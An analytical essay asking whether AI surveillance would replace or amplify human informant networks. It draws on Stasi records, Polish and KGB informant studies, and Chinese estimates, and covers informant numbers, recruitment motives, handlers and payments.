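# Would pervasive AI surveillance replace human informant networks or make them worse?

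## What is an informant network, and what would it mean for AI to replace one?

An informant is someone who reports on others to the authorities, usually in secret and more than once, while keeping an ordinary job and social life. An informant network consists of informants and the officials who recruit them, direct them and use their reports. Many secret police forces have run one, including the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, East Germany's secret police from 1950 to 1989. The Stasi's network is among the best documented because about 111 shelf-kilometres of Stasi files survive. The Stasi called its registered informants "unofficial collaborators", or IM after the German *Inoffizieller Mitarbeiter*, and had about 189,000 of them by 1989, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*.

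The Stasi existed to keep the Socialist Unity Party (SED) in power. Its motto was "shield and sword of the Party", which, as the historian Helge Heidemeyer points out in Münkel's *Staatssicherheit* (2015), a German reader on the Stasi, leaves out the people, the state and the constitution. The Stasi gave the party no warning before workers rose against the SED on 17 June 1953, and after that it wanted to know about everything. Its chief, Ernst Wollweber, said in 1954 that with good informants it should be able to "hear the grass grow" (Chronik der Wende, *Inoffizieller Mitarbeiter*). Two decades later its stated aim was prevention. In *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of "Operational Cases"* (1976), Mielke, the minister in charge, ordered officers to stop "hostile-negative forces" before they had any effect, and to use informants above all other means.

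### One informant, from first approach to closed file

The Stasi Records Archive (Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv) has published one informant's papers for use in schools. Its *Jugendliche Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter (IM)* gives her the invented name Ute. She was born in 1964. Her mother wanted to leave for West Germany, went to prison, lost custody of her children, and had to leave the country without them in 1975. In 1980 her mother published a leaflet naming Ute as someone East Germany would not allow to leave, which brought Ute to the attention of the local Stasi office.

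On 20 November 1980 a Stasi officer proposed in writing to approach a school pupil, whose file already held school assessments. The Stasi made up a cover story for the first meetings, and her head teacher helped arrange them. Five days after the proposal, she signed a promise to keep the contact secret. In December, while she was still only a candidate, a fellow pupil who was already an informant delivered a report on her. The officer proposed recruiting her on 9 March 1981, and the next day she signed a written commitment and became an informant with the cover name "Shenja". According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online document collection, recruits normally pledged themselves in writing and picked a cover name, and the officer then had to write a detailed report on the recruitment.

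Officers usually met informants in flats that tenants lent to the Stasi. Under Stasi rules, a meeting consisted of a personal conversation, the informant's report, and instructions for next time. The officer wrote up the meeting afterwards. The Stasi kept two files for the informant Shenja, one with 152 sheets about her and one with 199 sheets containing her reports.

She reported on two classmates in 1981, on a lecturer at her college in Dresden in 1983, and on a theology student in Jena in 1985. She also reported on the mood among history students. When she changed cities, one Stasi office transferred her to the next, and the Dresden office bungled its first attempt to reach her. In November 1985 she signed a receipt for a present for special achievements. A year later she married a full-time Stasi employee, and the Stasi ended the arrangement and archived her file in January 1987.

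Shenja was younger than most informants, and only 17 per cent of informants were women. The archive chose her case because it is useful for teaching. But the procedure was routine: a proposal, a background check, a pledge, meetings, reports and a file.

### Informant, denouncer, handler and analyst

A denunciation is a report that a citizen makes unasked, often once and often for private reasons. In his chapter on informants in Münkel's reader, Bernd Florath describes East German neighbours, colleagues and relatives who went to a boss, a party secretary, the police or the Stasi to gain an advantage or get even. The Stasi came to rely less on such people because it could not be sure of their motives and their reports were not always accurate. It preferred informants it had chosen, instructed and checked.

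A handler is the full-time officer who recruits, directs and debriefs an informant. Handlers also had to keep informants willing. Florath describes how officers used meetings to talk informants out of their remaining scruples and draw them into dependence. The two roles overlapped a little, because some experienced informants led others. In 1984 an officer proposed putting Shenja under one of them.

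Analysts, by contrast, read, compared and summarised what others had collected, and did not have to meet informants. Daniela Münkel, in her chapter, traces this work back to the shock of 1953, when Wollweber set up groups in Berlin and the districts to select what the leadership should know from a mass of individual reports.

People discussing AI can easily confuse analysing informants' reports with supplying them. Software that summarises ten thousand reports reduces the analyst's work, but somebody still has to supply the reports.

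### Five tasks

These people's work falls into five tasks: collecting what others say and do, gaining their trust, interpreting the information, acting on the conclusions, and deterring those who suspect someone is watching. The following sections examine how well AI could do each one.

The Stasi did not rely on informants alone to collect information. Its postal department had roughly two thousand staff in 1989, just over 500 in Berlin and three times as many in the districts, according to Arno Polzin's account in Münkel's reader. They steamed letters open, copied what looked relevant, glued the envelopes shut and tried to get them back into the post within twelve hours. Telephone taps were always tied to particular people or numbers, but the mail could also be searched more generally.

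The second task seems harder to mechanise. People tell a friend things that they would never put in a letter. Florath notes that the Stasi also recruited citizens who were openly loyal to the regime, but that nobody confided in them. It therefore looked for informants whose loyalty was less obvious. According to *The Stasi Files Unveiled*, guidelines from 1952 already called for informers who could win trust inside enemy groups.

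Handlers and analysts interpreted what informants reported, but informants did some of the interpreting too, since a colleague can often tell whether a remark was a joke. Some informants were specialists who wrote expert opinions. Leaders could still disregard good interpretation. In 1957 the party leader Walter Ulbricht called the Stasi's reports on the public mood harmful to the party, and the Stasi cut them back sharply.

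Acting on the result could mean arrest or what the Stasi called *Zersetzung*, literally "decomposition", which the Stasi Records Archive translates as "psychic demolition". Heidemeyer attributes its rise to the SED's desire for international recognition in the 1970s, which open repression hindered. The Stasi turned to methods that outsiders could not see, and studied opposition groups closely for points at which it could split them or make them harmless. Mielke's 1976 guideline covered such measures, which were meant to unsettle the regime's opponents, according to the Stasi-Mediathek's summary. Informants carried out much of this by sowing distrust, arranging failures and working their way into people's private lives. The Stasi sometimes turned the method on informants who had confessed to their friends, by truthfully spreading the word that they were Stasi informers.

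A case from Weimar shows the mixture. The Monday Circle was a group of young people, some of them punks, who met under the protection of the church and collected signatures against the stationing of missiles in East Germany. In January 1984 the Stasi opened a case against them with the declared goal of "liquidating" the circle. Officers secretly searched flats and followed members. At least three informants, all recruited years earlier, reported on the group. One of them, "Erika", appealed to the Stasi because her job, her living situation and her "motherly" manner brought her close to students. By June 1985 the circle no longer existed. In the documents in the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Operativer Vorgang „Inspirator“*, the Stasi concluded that Zersetzung had worked. But it had also arrested the four initiators over leaflets calling for an election boycott and let other members leave for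 West Germany, so it is hard to tell how much the informants contributed.

The fifth task, deterrence, works even when nobody is watching. Polzin writes that East Germans took a click on the telephone line or a late letter as a sign of the Stasi, often wrongly. Florath holds that fear of informers made many people fall silent. Stronger deterrence also makes collecting information harder because, as Florath points out, the authorities cannot easily find out what people think when people hide it.

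### What the AI techniques do

AI surveillance is the use of AI to collect, read, link or rank information about people. Three techniques matter most here.

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It compares the list from a camera image with the lists for stored photographs, such as those on identity cards, and returns the closest matches. The user gets a likely name and the place and time of the recording. A blurred image or a very large photo collection makes a wrong match more likely, and even from a correct match the user doesn't learn what the person said or why they were there.

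Data linking joins records that concern the same person or event: a phone number here, a bank card or a number plate there. Each record may be trivial. Joined up, they answer questions that nobody had in mind when the data came in. The security specialist Bruce Schneier gives an example in Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*. Search for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, went off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart, and you have a list of probable secret meetings. (A handler and an informant would leave the same trace.)

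Language models are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training lets them summarise, translate and sort documents by topic, answer questions about them, and write new text. Once other software has turned speech into text, they can do the same with conversations. Older filters searched messages for forbidden words, which people learned to avoid. A language model can often recognise a topic even when those words are absent. It also misses things and makes mistakes, though, as Schneier says, people do too. Because a model can write, it can also run an AI persona, a fake online identity used to win people's confidence or enter a group. AI would then be doing the second task, where informants seemed hardest to replace.

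### Substitute or complement

In economic terms, AI is a substitute for informants if it reduces the state's need for them, and a complement if it makes each informant more useful.

Suppose an informant in a factory mainly reports what colleagues say about their pay. If they say it in a chat group that a language model reads, the state can do without the informant. This is substitution. If they only speak freely at somebody's kitchen table, the model has no access to what they say, but a handler may be able to use phone records to work out who meets there and whom to recruit. This is complementarity, because the surveillance helps the state use informants. Both could happen in the same factory, so we have no reason to expect one answer for all five tasks.

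If AI complements informants, their number could still rise or fall. When each informant provides more information, a secret police force might get what it wants from fewer people, or it might find recruiting more worthwhile and do more of it.

Schneier argues that the need for human labour has always limited spying, and that AI removes this limit. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies China, argues that the country's surveillance state relies more on organised people than on advanced technology. Arash Beidollahkhani, a researcher on authoritarian politics, argues in *Why Human Informants Still Matter in the Age of AI Surveillance* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that AI has amplified human informing rather than replaced it.

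If Pei or Beidollahkhani is right, AI could make informant networks worse, and "worse" can mean several things. There could be more informants. Each could do more harm, for example because a remark reported in 2026 is matched with ten years of messages instead of sitting unread in a cabinet. Or people could find informants harder to avoid. An East German could keep quiet around a known party loyalist and talk to a friend, but that helps less if the handler can use the friend's data to work out how to recruit the friend.

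## How many people informed, and what set the number?

The figure of 189,000 informants comes from a study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs and replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). That is about one informant for every 90 East Germans. Most of the figure comes from the Stasi's own statistics for the end of 1988, which list 173,081 informants for the domestic departments. Müller-Enbergs added 13,400 informants in East Germany and 1,550 in West Germany who worked for the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm, and a few small groups such as prisoners who informed on their cellmates, according to the Stasi-Mediathek.

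About 620,000 people informed for the Stasi over its lifetime, a figure often rounded to 600,000. That total fits what historians know about how long informants stayed, which was six to ten years or longer on average. At six to ten years each, 620,000 informants would make an average network of roughly 95,000 to 160,000 between 1950 and 1989.

The network's growth is much harder to establish. In *Rezension*, his 2009 review of Müller-Enbergs's volume of statistics, the historian Clemens Vollnhals points out that reliable totals exist only for 1983 to 1985 and for 1988. Müller-Enbergs extrapolated the totals for other years, including a peak of 203,000 in 1977, from sources he himself calls very thin. The Stasi Records Archive notes that the Stasi also changed its definition of an informant several times.

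Better records survive for the region of Frankfurt/Oder, on the Polish border. The Stasi had 533 informants there in 1952, 2,986 in 1965 and 4,977 in 1985, so the network grew more than fivefold in the first thirteen years and by two thirds in the next twenty. The region's peak came eight years after the supposed national peak, which is a reason not to rely on the 1977 figure.

According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the national informant network grew in bursts around the uprising of June 1953, before the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961, and during the détente of the 1970s, when contacts with West Germany multiplied. The density of informants also varied by region and was highest around Cottbus.

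### The dispute over the Stasi figures

In 2013 Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, a historian at the agency that kept the Stasi's files, argued in his book *Stasi konkret* that the real number of informants was about 109,000. One of the two groups he left out was some 30,000 people whom the Stasi had registered for providing a flat, a telephone or a postal address. Kowalczuk pointed out that officers often rented such flats themselves under a false identity, so there was no informant, or used the flat of someone already registered as an informant, who might then be counted twice.

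The other group was about 33,000 "societal collaborators for security", who were openly loyal citizens. Florath observed that nobody confided in them. Kowalczuk thought many of them dealt with the Stasi much as any official did in the course of work.

The German government defended the figure of 189,000 when members of parliament asked about it. Its answer, the Bundestag's *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (2013), gives the Stasi's own count without the two groups as 109,281. The government relied partly on the law, which defines anyone who agreed to supply the Stasi with information as an informant, whatever category the Stasi used. But it also conceded that the foreign intelligence arm's roughly 15,000 informants may already be in the Stasi's total. If they are, Müller-Enbergs counted them twice and the old estimate of 174,000 was about right.

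The BStU, Kowalczuk's employer, then tested his objections on the files. For its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014), two researchers pulled 872 files on secret meeting places active at the end of 1988. Only 502 were usable, and 245 of those (49 per cent) corresponded to no separate civilian.

This seems to strongly support Kowalczuk, but in 1983 the Stasi ordered its offices to list flats without a recruited keeper separately, outside the informant count, and they had mostly done so by about the end of 1984. The researchers checked 182 index cards and found only four mistakes. They suspect that officers clearing their cabinets in autumn 1989 destroyed more of the files with real people in them, which would leave too many empty files in the sample.

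The Stasi's statistics for the end of 1988 show 25,730 meeting places with a keeper and 6,503 without. If the sample was nonetheless representative, 49 per cent of all these places actually had no keeper, and the informant total is about 9,000, or 5 per cent, too high. Double registration matters even less, since the researchers found only a dozen or so possible cases. But most of the keepers who did exist only provided a meeting place. Of 257, only 71 also delivered reports, and 33 of those reported on individuals.

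BStU examined all 144 files on loyal citizens from one county office, Nordhausen. Thirteen contained no reports. Fifty-one people had reported only on matters at work, while 43 had also reported on people or events from their free time. Only about a third had signed a pledge. The agency concluded that it couldn't clearly separate official contact from informing, and kept both groups in the total.

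Its report also describes a bigger flaw that affects every category. The statistics count files, and many "active" files lay untouched in officers' steel cabinets for long periods, though the report doesn't estimate how many. So 189,000 is better read as the number of people the Stasi had on its books than as the number who were giving it information in 1989, which must have been lower.

The Stasi's most important category of informants was those in contact with suspected enemies or working directly on suspects. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, it had about 3,900 of these in December 1988, or 2 per cent of its 189,000 informants. Many others reported on friends and colleagues, but the hardest of the five tasks, winning the trust of people with something to hide, fell mainly to a small minority. Anyone asking whether AI could replace "the informants" has to decide which informants they mean.

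### Other countries

Counts from other systems are hard to compare with the East German ones. *The bureaucratic politics of authoritarian repression*, by the political scientist Henry Thomson, analyses yearly counts of registered collaborators in Poland by district. For China, Minxin Pei pieced together an estimate from local governments' annual reports, which he explains in a 2024 WBUR radio interview, *Inside China's citizen spy network*.

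| System | Informants | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany, end of 1988 | 109,281 | Registered informants, without providers of flats, phones and addresses and without "societal collaborators" (Bundestag) |
| East Germany, 1989 | about 189,000 | All registered categories, plus the foreign intelligence arm's informants (Stasi-Mediathek) |
| Poland, 1975–80 | 1,132 per district where the secret police gained offices, 773 per district elsewhere | Averages from a statistical model; collaborators registered with the main domestic departments (Thomson) |
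| China, estimate given in 2024 | 15 to 16 million | Informants run by local party and government bodies, without those run by the police (WBUR) |

East Germany had far more informants per head than its neighbours. Multiplying the Polish averages by Poland's 17 old districts gives roughly 18,000 informants. This estimate is crude, but Poland had about twice East Germany's population, so even a large error would leave it with far fewer informants per head.

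On these figures, China had one informant for every 88 people (16 million among 1.4 billion), which is not far from East Germany's ratio. The resemblance is partly coincidence, because the two totals came about so differently, and Pei's total has the same weakness as the Stasi's. The Chinese informants delivered an average of 0.4 pieces of information each, from which Pei concludes that roughly 60 per cent did nothing. The share would be higher if some informants delivered more than one piece.

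### Informants per officer

The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, so there were two informants for every employee, or 1.2 using the narrower count of 109,281 informants.

But most of those employees never met an informant. They included people who steamed open letters and the staff of the foreign intelligence arm. The Stasi's Main Department XX, which dealt with the churches and the opposition, gives a better idea of a handler's load. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, it had 461 staff in autumn 1989, and more than 200 of them ran its just over 1,500 informants. That is about seven informants per handler.

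The ratio of informants to agents seems to be far higher in China. In Kuo's *The Sentinel State*, an interview for the magazine *The Diplomat*, Pei says the police have about 100,000 domestic security agents. With 16 million informants, that is 160 for each agent. Pei stresses that China's secret police is small for the country's population. It would have 8.4 million officers if it had as many per person as the Stasi did.

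But the two ratios don't measure the same thing. The 16 million work for local party and government bodies, so the 100,000 agents don't handle them. The Chinese ratio also leaves out the agents' own informants, because the police keep most information about them secret. Ordinary police run informants as well, and China has about 2 million uniformed officers. Dividing the 16 million by the number of officers instead gives eight to one. The East German figure also leaves out some informants, because Müller-Enbergs did not count those who worked for the criminal police.

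The figure of 160 shows that China has spread the handling of informants far beyond its secret police. It doesn't measure how many informants one officer with modern technology can manage.

### Careers: Poland after 1975

In 1975, the number of police offices in Poland changed for reasons unrelated to surveillance. This provides a rare chance to test whether a secret police force recruits as many informants as it needs to keep watch.

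Poland's party leader, Edward Gierek, wanted to weaken the regional party bosses, so he split their 17 large districts into 49 small ones. Each new district got a full set of state institutions, including a secret police headquarters. The territory and population stayed the same, but an area that had once had one police chief now had two, three or more.

Thomson uses difference-in-differences, comparing how informant numbers changed in old districts that were split and in those left whole. Before 1975 the numbers had risen at a very similar rate in both groups. If they then rose faster in the split districts, and nothing else happened to those districts alone, the split is the likely cause. To compare the same areas over time, Thomson adds up the informants of the new small districts within each old boundary.

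The main analysis covers 14 of the old districts from 1957 to 1980. After the reform, split districts had 1,132 informants on average and undivided ones 773, a difference of 359. The gap widened year by year, from 95 at the end of 1975 to 304 in 1977 and 489 in 1980, with no sign of levelling off. Districts that gained one or two headquarters had a little over 200 more informants, but those differences could be due to chance. Districts that gained three had 554 more.

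Thomson explains this by competition between officers. The reform more than tripled the number of regional leadership posts, and superiors judged candidates partly by how many informants they had registered. The reform also disrupted the informant networks, and by early 1976 the leadership in Warsaw was ordering local chiefs to reverse the fall in numbers. Chiefs with several rivals nearby had the most reason to compete on informant numbers.

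The leadership knew that officers signed up useless informants to look good. It dismissed large numbers of unproductive ones in the mid-1950s and cleared out the network again after the reform, but the totals kept climbing.

This result is uncertain because the whole comparison depends on the only three districts that escaped division: Olsztyn, Opole and Szczecin. With so few districts, statistical tests tend to overstate how certain results are. When Thomson adjusts for population, the estimate drops to 284 and is no longer statistically significant by the usual standards, though the population figures are themselves rough.

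The explanation is also less certain than the effect. More headquarters may have meant more officers with time to recruit, which would have raised the number of informants without any rivalry. Thomson has no direct evidence of what the chiefs were thinking. Either way, the size of the network depended on how the police were organised, not just on how much there was to find out.

Threats also affected the number of informants. Strikes and riots broke out in parts of Poland in June 1976, and districts that saw unrest ended up with 324 more informants than those that did not. The administrative reform seems to have added about as many, with an effect of 367 in the same calculation. Thomson treats this comparison with caution because the reform could itself have influenced where people protested.

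### Elite politics: why East Germany and Romania built more

Careers may explain why one Polish district had more informants than another, but not why Poland had so few compared with East Germany. Thomson takes up the second question in *Watching the Watchers*, a book on six communist states in Central and Eastern Europe.

Each of the six countries had a single ruling party, a planned economy, and a secret police built on the Soviet model. In the early 1950s their services were also similar in size relative to population, ranging from 0.6 officers per thousand citizens in East Germany to 1.4 in Poland. By 1989 East Germany had more than five per thousand.

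Thomson traces the split to Stalin's death in March 1953. A secret police force protects a dictatorship but can also turn on its leaders, so leaders let it grow only if they are confident they can control it. In East Germany and Romania, the leadership survived the upheavals after 1953 and kept control of the police, and the services expanded. In Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, the leaders fell and the ruling group lost control of the police. The new leaders limited what the police could do, accepting a greater risk of unrest.

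*Chekists and Secret Informants* (Thomson 2024), a chapter of the same book, tests this with figures on officers and informants in all six countries from 1945 to 1989. It again uses difference-in-differences, this time comparing countries. After 1953, the services shrank in the four countries that changed leaders and kept growing in the other two.

Thomson has data on only six countries and acknowledges its limits. East Germany also had a special reason to build a large service, because it bordered a richer, freer German state to which its citizens could flee until 1961. Romania had no such neighbour, which supports Thomson's case, but the case then depends heavily on Romania.

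### Would better technology shrink the numbers?

The Polish evidence suggests that the number of informants did not depend only on the need for information, which gives reason to doubt that AI would reduce it wherever AI can substitute for informants. A district chief in 1977 who hoped for a post in Warsaw wanted a longer list of informants than the chief in the next district, because his superiors judged him on it. Software that read every letter in the district would have given him more information about its inhabitants, but it would not have shortened his list.

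Poland's secret police identified its idle informants by hand at least twice, but it went on rewarding officers for recruitment when it could have judged them on something else. AI might encourage agencies to change what they reward, since software can easily show which informants have delivered nothing for a year, and a ministry that wanted to save money could drop them. The Polish case suggests that agencies may keep rewarding recruitment even when they have this information.

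According to Thomson's work on the six countries, the four smaller services stayed small because their leaders had once lost control of the police and did not want a powerful service again, not because they had found a better way of gathering information. AI surveillance would not remove that fear, because whoever runs the system would also know a great deal about the leadership. Pei told WBUR that China's rulers divide surveillance among many bodies so that no single agency has all the information and all the agents. Leaders with that worry have a reason to keep informants who report to someone other than the people running the AI system.

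Informant numbers could still fall. Thomson's evidence comes from communist bureaucracies that had nothing like today's technology, and a state short of money might well cut its informants once it had a cheaper source of information. But any fall would depend not only on how good the software is, but also on what officers gain by recruiting and whom the leaders trust.

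## Why did people inform?

Most East German informants agreed to inform because of their political ideals, Müller-Enbergs concluded in a 2008 study reported by DW at the time. Money mattered little, the study found, and blackmail was rare. *Motivation for Intelligence-Service Work* (Müller-Enbergs, 2023) again ranks ideology first in everyday East German life, but finds very different motives among prisoners and soldiers.

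### The Stasi's own surveys

Much of the evidence comes from the Stasi itself, which studied its informants' motives to recruit more of them. In 1967 M. Hempel, a doctoral candidate at the Stasi's law school, gave a questionnaire to informants in the Potsdam district and let them name several reasons for agreeing to inform. About 60 per cent said they had recognised that the work was socially necessary, and 49 per cent said they had felt a moral duty. Personal gain was cited by 27 per cent, and threats or blackmail by 23 per cent. Social necessity was named by 83 per cent of SED members, compared with 41 per cent of informants who belonged to no party.

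Anyone filling in a questionnaire for the secret police has good reason to sound loyal, so the 23 per cent who mentioned threats are more informative than the 60 per cent who mentioned necessity. Even Hempel called the 23 per cent figure surprisingly high. Müller-Enbergs points out, however, that Hempel never said how many people were questioned.

A year later two other Stasi researchers, Seidler and Schmidt, found that officers in the district of Karl-Marx-Stadt (now Chemnitz) had recorded political conviction as the basis for 81 per cent of their recruitments and compromising material for only 7.7 per cent. Miller (1997) doubts these figures in *The Stasi Legacy*, a doctoral thesis on Stasi informants. Under the Stasi's 1958 guidelines, officers were to recruit mainly through conviction and use compromising material only when nothing else would work, so an officer who had blackmailed somebody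 had good reason to record the recruitment as something else.

Hempel's tables, which the Stasi-Mediathek has put online, show that the officers' labels for how they recruited informants poorly matched the informants' own accounts. Of the informants labelled as recruited "through political conviction", 10 per cent said they had not agreed voluntarily, while 76 per cent of those labelled as recruited with compromising material said they had agreed voluntarily.

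Müller-Enbergs argues that motives depended on how free a person was to refuse. Prisoners had the least freedom. Of the 166 prisoner informants covered by a 1987 Stasi report, 55 per cent had agreed to inform in order to make "reparations", in particular by withdrawing an application to emigrate. Another 40 per cent wanted personal advantages, above all early release, and 5 per cent hoped the Stasi would let them leave for West Germany. The report listed none as motivated by political conviction. Müller-Enbergs suspects that such conviction was also weaker among conscripts, most of whom stopped informing when their military service ended.

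West Germans who spied for the Stasi had the most freedom because they lived outside its reach. For this group, the figures from the two sides contradict each other almost completely.

| Informants and source of the figures | Conviction or duty | Personal gain | Threats or past offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potsdam district, 1967: informants' own answers, several allowed (Müller-Enbergs) | 60.5% named social necessity | 27.4% | 23.4% |
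| Karl-Marx-Stadt district, 1968: officers' classification (Miller) | 81% | not given | 7.7% |
| Prisoners, 1987: Stasi report (Müller-Enbergs) | none listed | 40%, plus 5% hoping to emigrate | 55% "reparations" |
| West German agents, 1988: Stasi foreign intelligence (Müller-Enbergs) | 60% | 27% | under 1% |
| Exposed agents, 1960: West German domestic intelligence (Müller-Enbergs) | 14% | 34% | 43% |

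The West German authorities knew only about agents who had been caught. A spy facing trial was better off claiming to have been threatened than admitting to believing in the cause, and Müller-Enbergs thinks many made that claim. But Stasi officers preferred to report that their agents were believers, so the true share of believers probably lies between 14 and 60 per cent.

### What the files and the interviews leave out

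Miller interviewed ten former informants in 1994 and 1995 and read the Stasi files on eight of them. For those eight, she could compare the informant's account of the recruitment with the Stasi's, though each had its own gaps.

The Stasi's terms for motives did not include fear. An officer who frightened a candidate into signing would record a "desire to make amends". He also could not easily write that someone had agreed because it was the easiest thing to do at that moment. One of Miller's interviewees, "Wolfgang", said he had never been able to say no. Officers often knew little about motives. In 1973 researchers at the Stasi's law school found that 80 per cent of the assessments they examined listed outward facts about a candidate and did not address the person's attitudes at all.

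The informants spoke a few years after East Germany collapsed, when many Germans despised them. "Katrin", who was born in 1960 and had never known the country without the Wall, said that helping the Stasi had seemed the most normal thing in the world. Miller finds this believable given Katrin's life story, but notes that such people may now exaggerate their conviction to justify themselves. Another woman, "Sonnenblume", said she informed because she was intensely attracted to her handler, but when Miller pressed her, she admitted that she might be overstating it.

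Motives also changed after recruitment. Hempel asked the Potsdam informants for their present reasons as well as their original ones. The share citing social necessity had risen to 78 per cent and the share citing "self-satisfaction" had doubled to 25 per cent, while the share citing threats had fallen to 13 per cent. The Stasi credited its handlers for the change, but some of it may be flattery, or people coming to believe in what they were already doing.

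### The handler's part

The recruitment of "Rolf" shows how a good handler could persuade a half-willing candidate. "Rolf" was an environmental activist who thought East Germany did too little about pollution but had not given up on the state. The officers opened the recruitment meeting by discussing the recent summit between Reagan and Gorbachev in Reykjavik, moved on to the environment, and then asked him to help protect peace by watching for spies near a Soviet training ground. He thought this was a good cause and signed. Later they told him to report on his own acquaintances, and he eventually broke off contact.

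"Stephana" first informed out of fear. In May 1985 the Stasi took her from her home, questioned her about a friend's attempt to escape, and dropped the threat of prosecution in return for her help. For weeks she felt followed. Four months later she signed a formal pledge, insisting that it include the word "further" to show that her cooperation resulted from that interrogation. But she came to see her handler as a good friend, in part because he criticised the state in front of her, and she kept informing until the Stasi collapsed. In a Stasi study that Miller cites, ten of 21 informants compared their handler to a friend or even a best friend. These friendships were unequal, because the handler had a file on the informant, who might not know the handler's real name.

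Mark Drumbl and Barbora Holá put such feelings at the centre of *Informers Up Close*, their book about people who reported to the State Security police in communist Czechoslovakia. They propose a model of "informing as intimacy". Waters (2025), reviewing the book in *Former Informers*, summarises this as informing driven by emotions such as fear, desire, resentment and devotion. The model suits someone like "Stephana" better than a survey does, because a survey records a single motive and she would have given different ones in 1985 and 1989. But it doesn't measure how common each emotion was. Drumbl and Holá also use the model to criticise the Czech state's punitive treatment of former informants, so they have a practical reason to stress how much individual cases differ.

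### Money

Most informants received no wage, but they got bonuses and presents, often on a birthday or a state anniversary. The Stasi preferred to give goods that were hard to find in the shops. Seidler and Schmidt asked informants and handlers what worked best. Among the informants, 38 per cent named praise, 23 per cent a state decoration and 22 per cent money. But 58 per cent of the handlers said they mainly gave money. Informants may have been too embarrassed to choose money. The handlers had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often they gave it, because the guidelines discouraged them from relying on it.

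Even a small sum or present could bind informants, because accepting it left them a little more compromised. "Sonnenblume", who used a wheelchair, once asked her handler for West German marks to buy spare parts, and was disgusted with herself after taking the money.

In *The Price of Collaboration* (2020), the political scientist Barbara Piotrowska tests whether payments to Stasi informants varied with local conditions. She built a data set from the folders of almost 300 informants, including the rewards each one received, and compared areas where people could watch West German television with areas the signal did not reach. This comparison is useful because reception depended mainly on where people lived relative to the transmitters, so it probably had little to do with how the Stasi treated its informants.

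She treats the informant network as a market. If West German news makes East Germans think less of their government, fewer of them will inform for the same reward, so the supply of informants falls. Demand rises because the Stasi worries about what viewers might do and wants more informants in areas that receive the broadcasts. Both changes raise the reward the Stasi has to offer. But the fall in supply reduces the number of informants while the rise in demand increases it, and theory alone can't show which effect is stronger.

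Informants in areas with West German television reception received about 70 East German marks a year more than those without, or less than six marks a month. The difference was roughly the annual cost of an East German television subscription. It suggests that rewards varied with circumstances, but hardly that people informed on their friends for the money. The result also doesn't show whether informants had become more reluctant or the Stasi keener, since either would raise payments. Piotrowska herself notes that the evidence linking West German television to protest in East Germany is weak, which leaves some doubt about the first half of the mechanism.

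### A contract that depended on trust

*Contracting for Counterintelligence*, by the economic historian Mark Harrison (2019), analyses 21 reports on individual informants from the archive in Lithuania of the KGB, the Soviet secret police. KGB officers wrote them, nearly all in the early 1960s, to teach colleagues good practice. The reports cover only successes, so they show how the KGB thought informing should work.

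Recruits signed a handwritten promise to cooperate or to keep the cooperation secret. The KGB promised nothing in writing, but handlers offered protection or the withdrawal of a threat, and both sides often behaved as if they had a deal. Economists would call this an incomplete contract because it could not specify in advance what counted as good work. It also might not name the people to watch, and it had no end date. A recruit could sign and then turn up late, pretend to forget assignments or refuse to put anything in writing. Seven of the 18 informants whose early conduct is known held back in ways like these.

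This explains why the KGB spent so much effort on informants both before and after they signed. One candidate had twelve conversations with an officer before the KGB believed he was sincere. Afterwards, handlers checked reports against other sources, lectured reluctant informants on politics, and occasionally rewarded them, in one case by finding a job for an informant's wife.

A willing informant was useless if nobody else trusted him. "Nevskii" worked in the port of Klaipėda, spoke English and Swedish, and had no objection to informing on foreign sailors. But the sailors found him arrogant and told him nothing, and he produced results only after his handler taught him to behave better. The KGB used informants because it could not otherwise see inside networks of friends, so it depended on those friends trusting the informant and lost its access if they found him out.

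The KGB could not always create this trust. In one case it sent an informant into a group of young people whose families had moved to Lithuania from South America and who wanted to leave again. The group turned him away, so the KGB recruited two of the fathers, who feared that their sons would end up in a labour camp, and then recruited the sons, whose friends already trusted them. Harrison adds that the fear of informants made the KGB's own work harder, since some people rejected an approach on suspicion alone.

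Trust in the handler mattered too. "Ruta", a former prisoner from the Lithuanian resistance, had changed his mind about Soviet rule and offered his services to the KGB. He was useful only because his old comrades still trusted him, but this also meant that the loyal citizens he now admired avoided him. He missed meetings, drank, and became seriously ill. In his account, which a ghost-writer probably polished for an internal KGB journal, he recovered partly because his handler visited him "just like a father".

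### When is consent real?

According to the reports, 19 of Harrison's 21 informants agreed without an explicit threat. Harrison warns against taking this at face value, because two thirds of them had something in their past that the KGB could have used, such as service in the German army. Someone in that position could guess what might follow a refusal and agree before anyone mentioned it. Harrison cites a Stasi case from the historian Gary Bruce in which an officer was ready to threaten a candidate with his wife's prosecution over anti-communist leaflets, but the man agreed first and so counted as a volunteer.

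According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi exploited private hardship, compromising material and fear comparatively often in the 1950s and 1960s to coerce people into informing. It first had to find something to exploit, and AI could now speed up that search.

Coercion of this kind also happens under current regimes. For *I don't want to be a Zirabzan or Mokhber* (both Persian words mean informant), Beidollahkhani (2026) interviewed people in Iran whom security and ideological institutions had coerced into informing. He argues that the Islamic Republic reshapes public trust so that people come to accept surveillance as routine. Because he sought out people who had been coerced, his interviews can't show what share of Iranian informants were coerced. In an essay for Small Wars Journal, he gives a broader list of motives that includes ideology, ambition, jealousy and job insecurity, and mentions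 people who join reluctantly and tell themselves they have no choice.

### People who refused

Some informants did have a choice. Miller concludes that refusing the Stasi rarely had bad consequences, but people could only discover this by refusing. When officers approached Martin Schubert, he insisted that his wife join the meeting and told them he could never keep a secret, which she confirmed. The officers left and did not come back, though Schubert long expected something to happen. Another man got away with saying that he wasn't the informing type. A third agreed to inform, then rarely came to meetings and said only nice things about people, until the Stasi lost interest.

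According to Harrison, the KGB also had no fixed penalty for refusing to inform, but candidates did not know that. Someone who refused could still lose a trip abroad or a management job.

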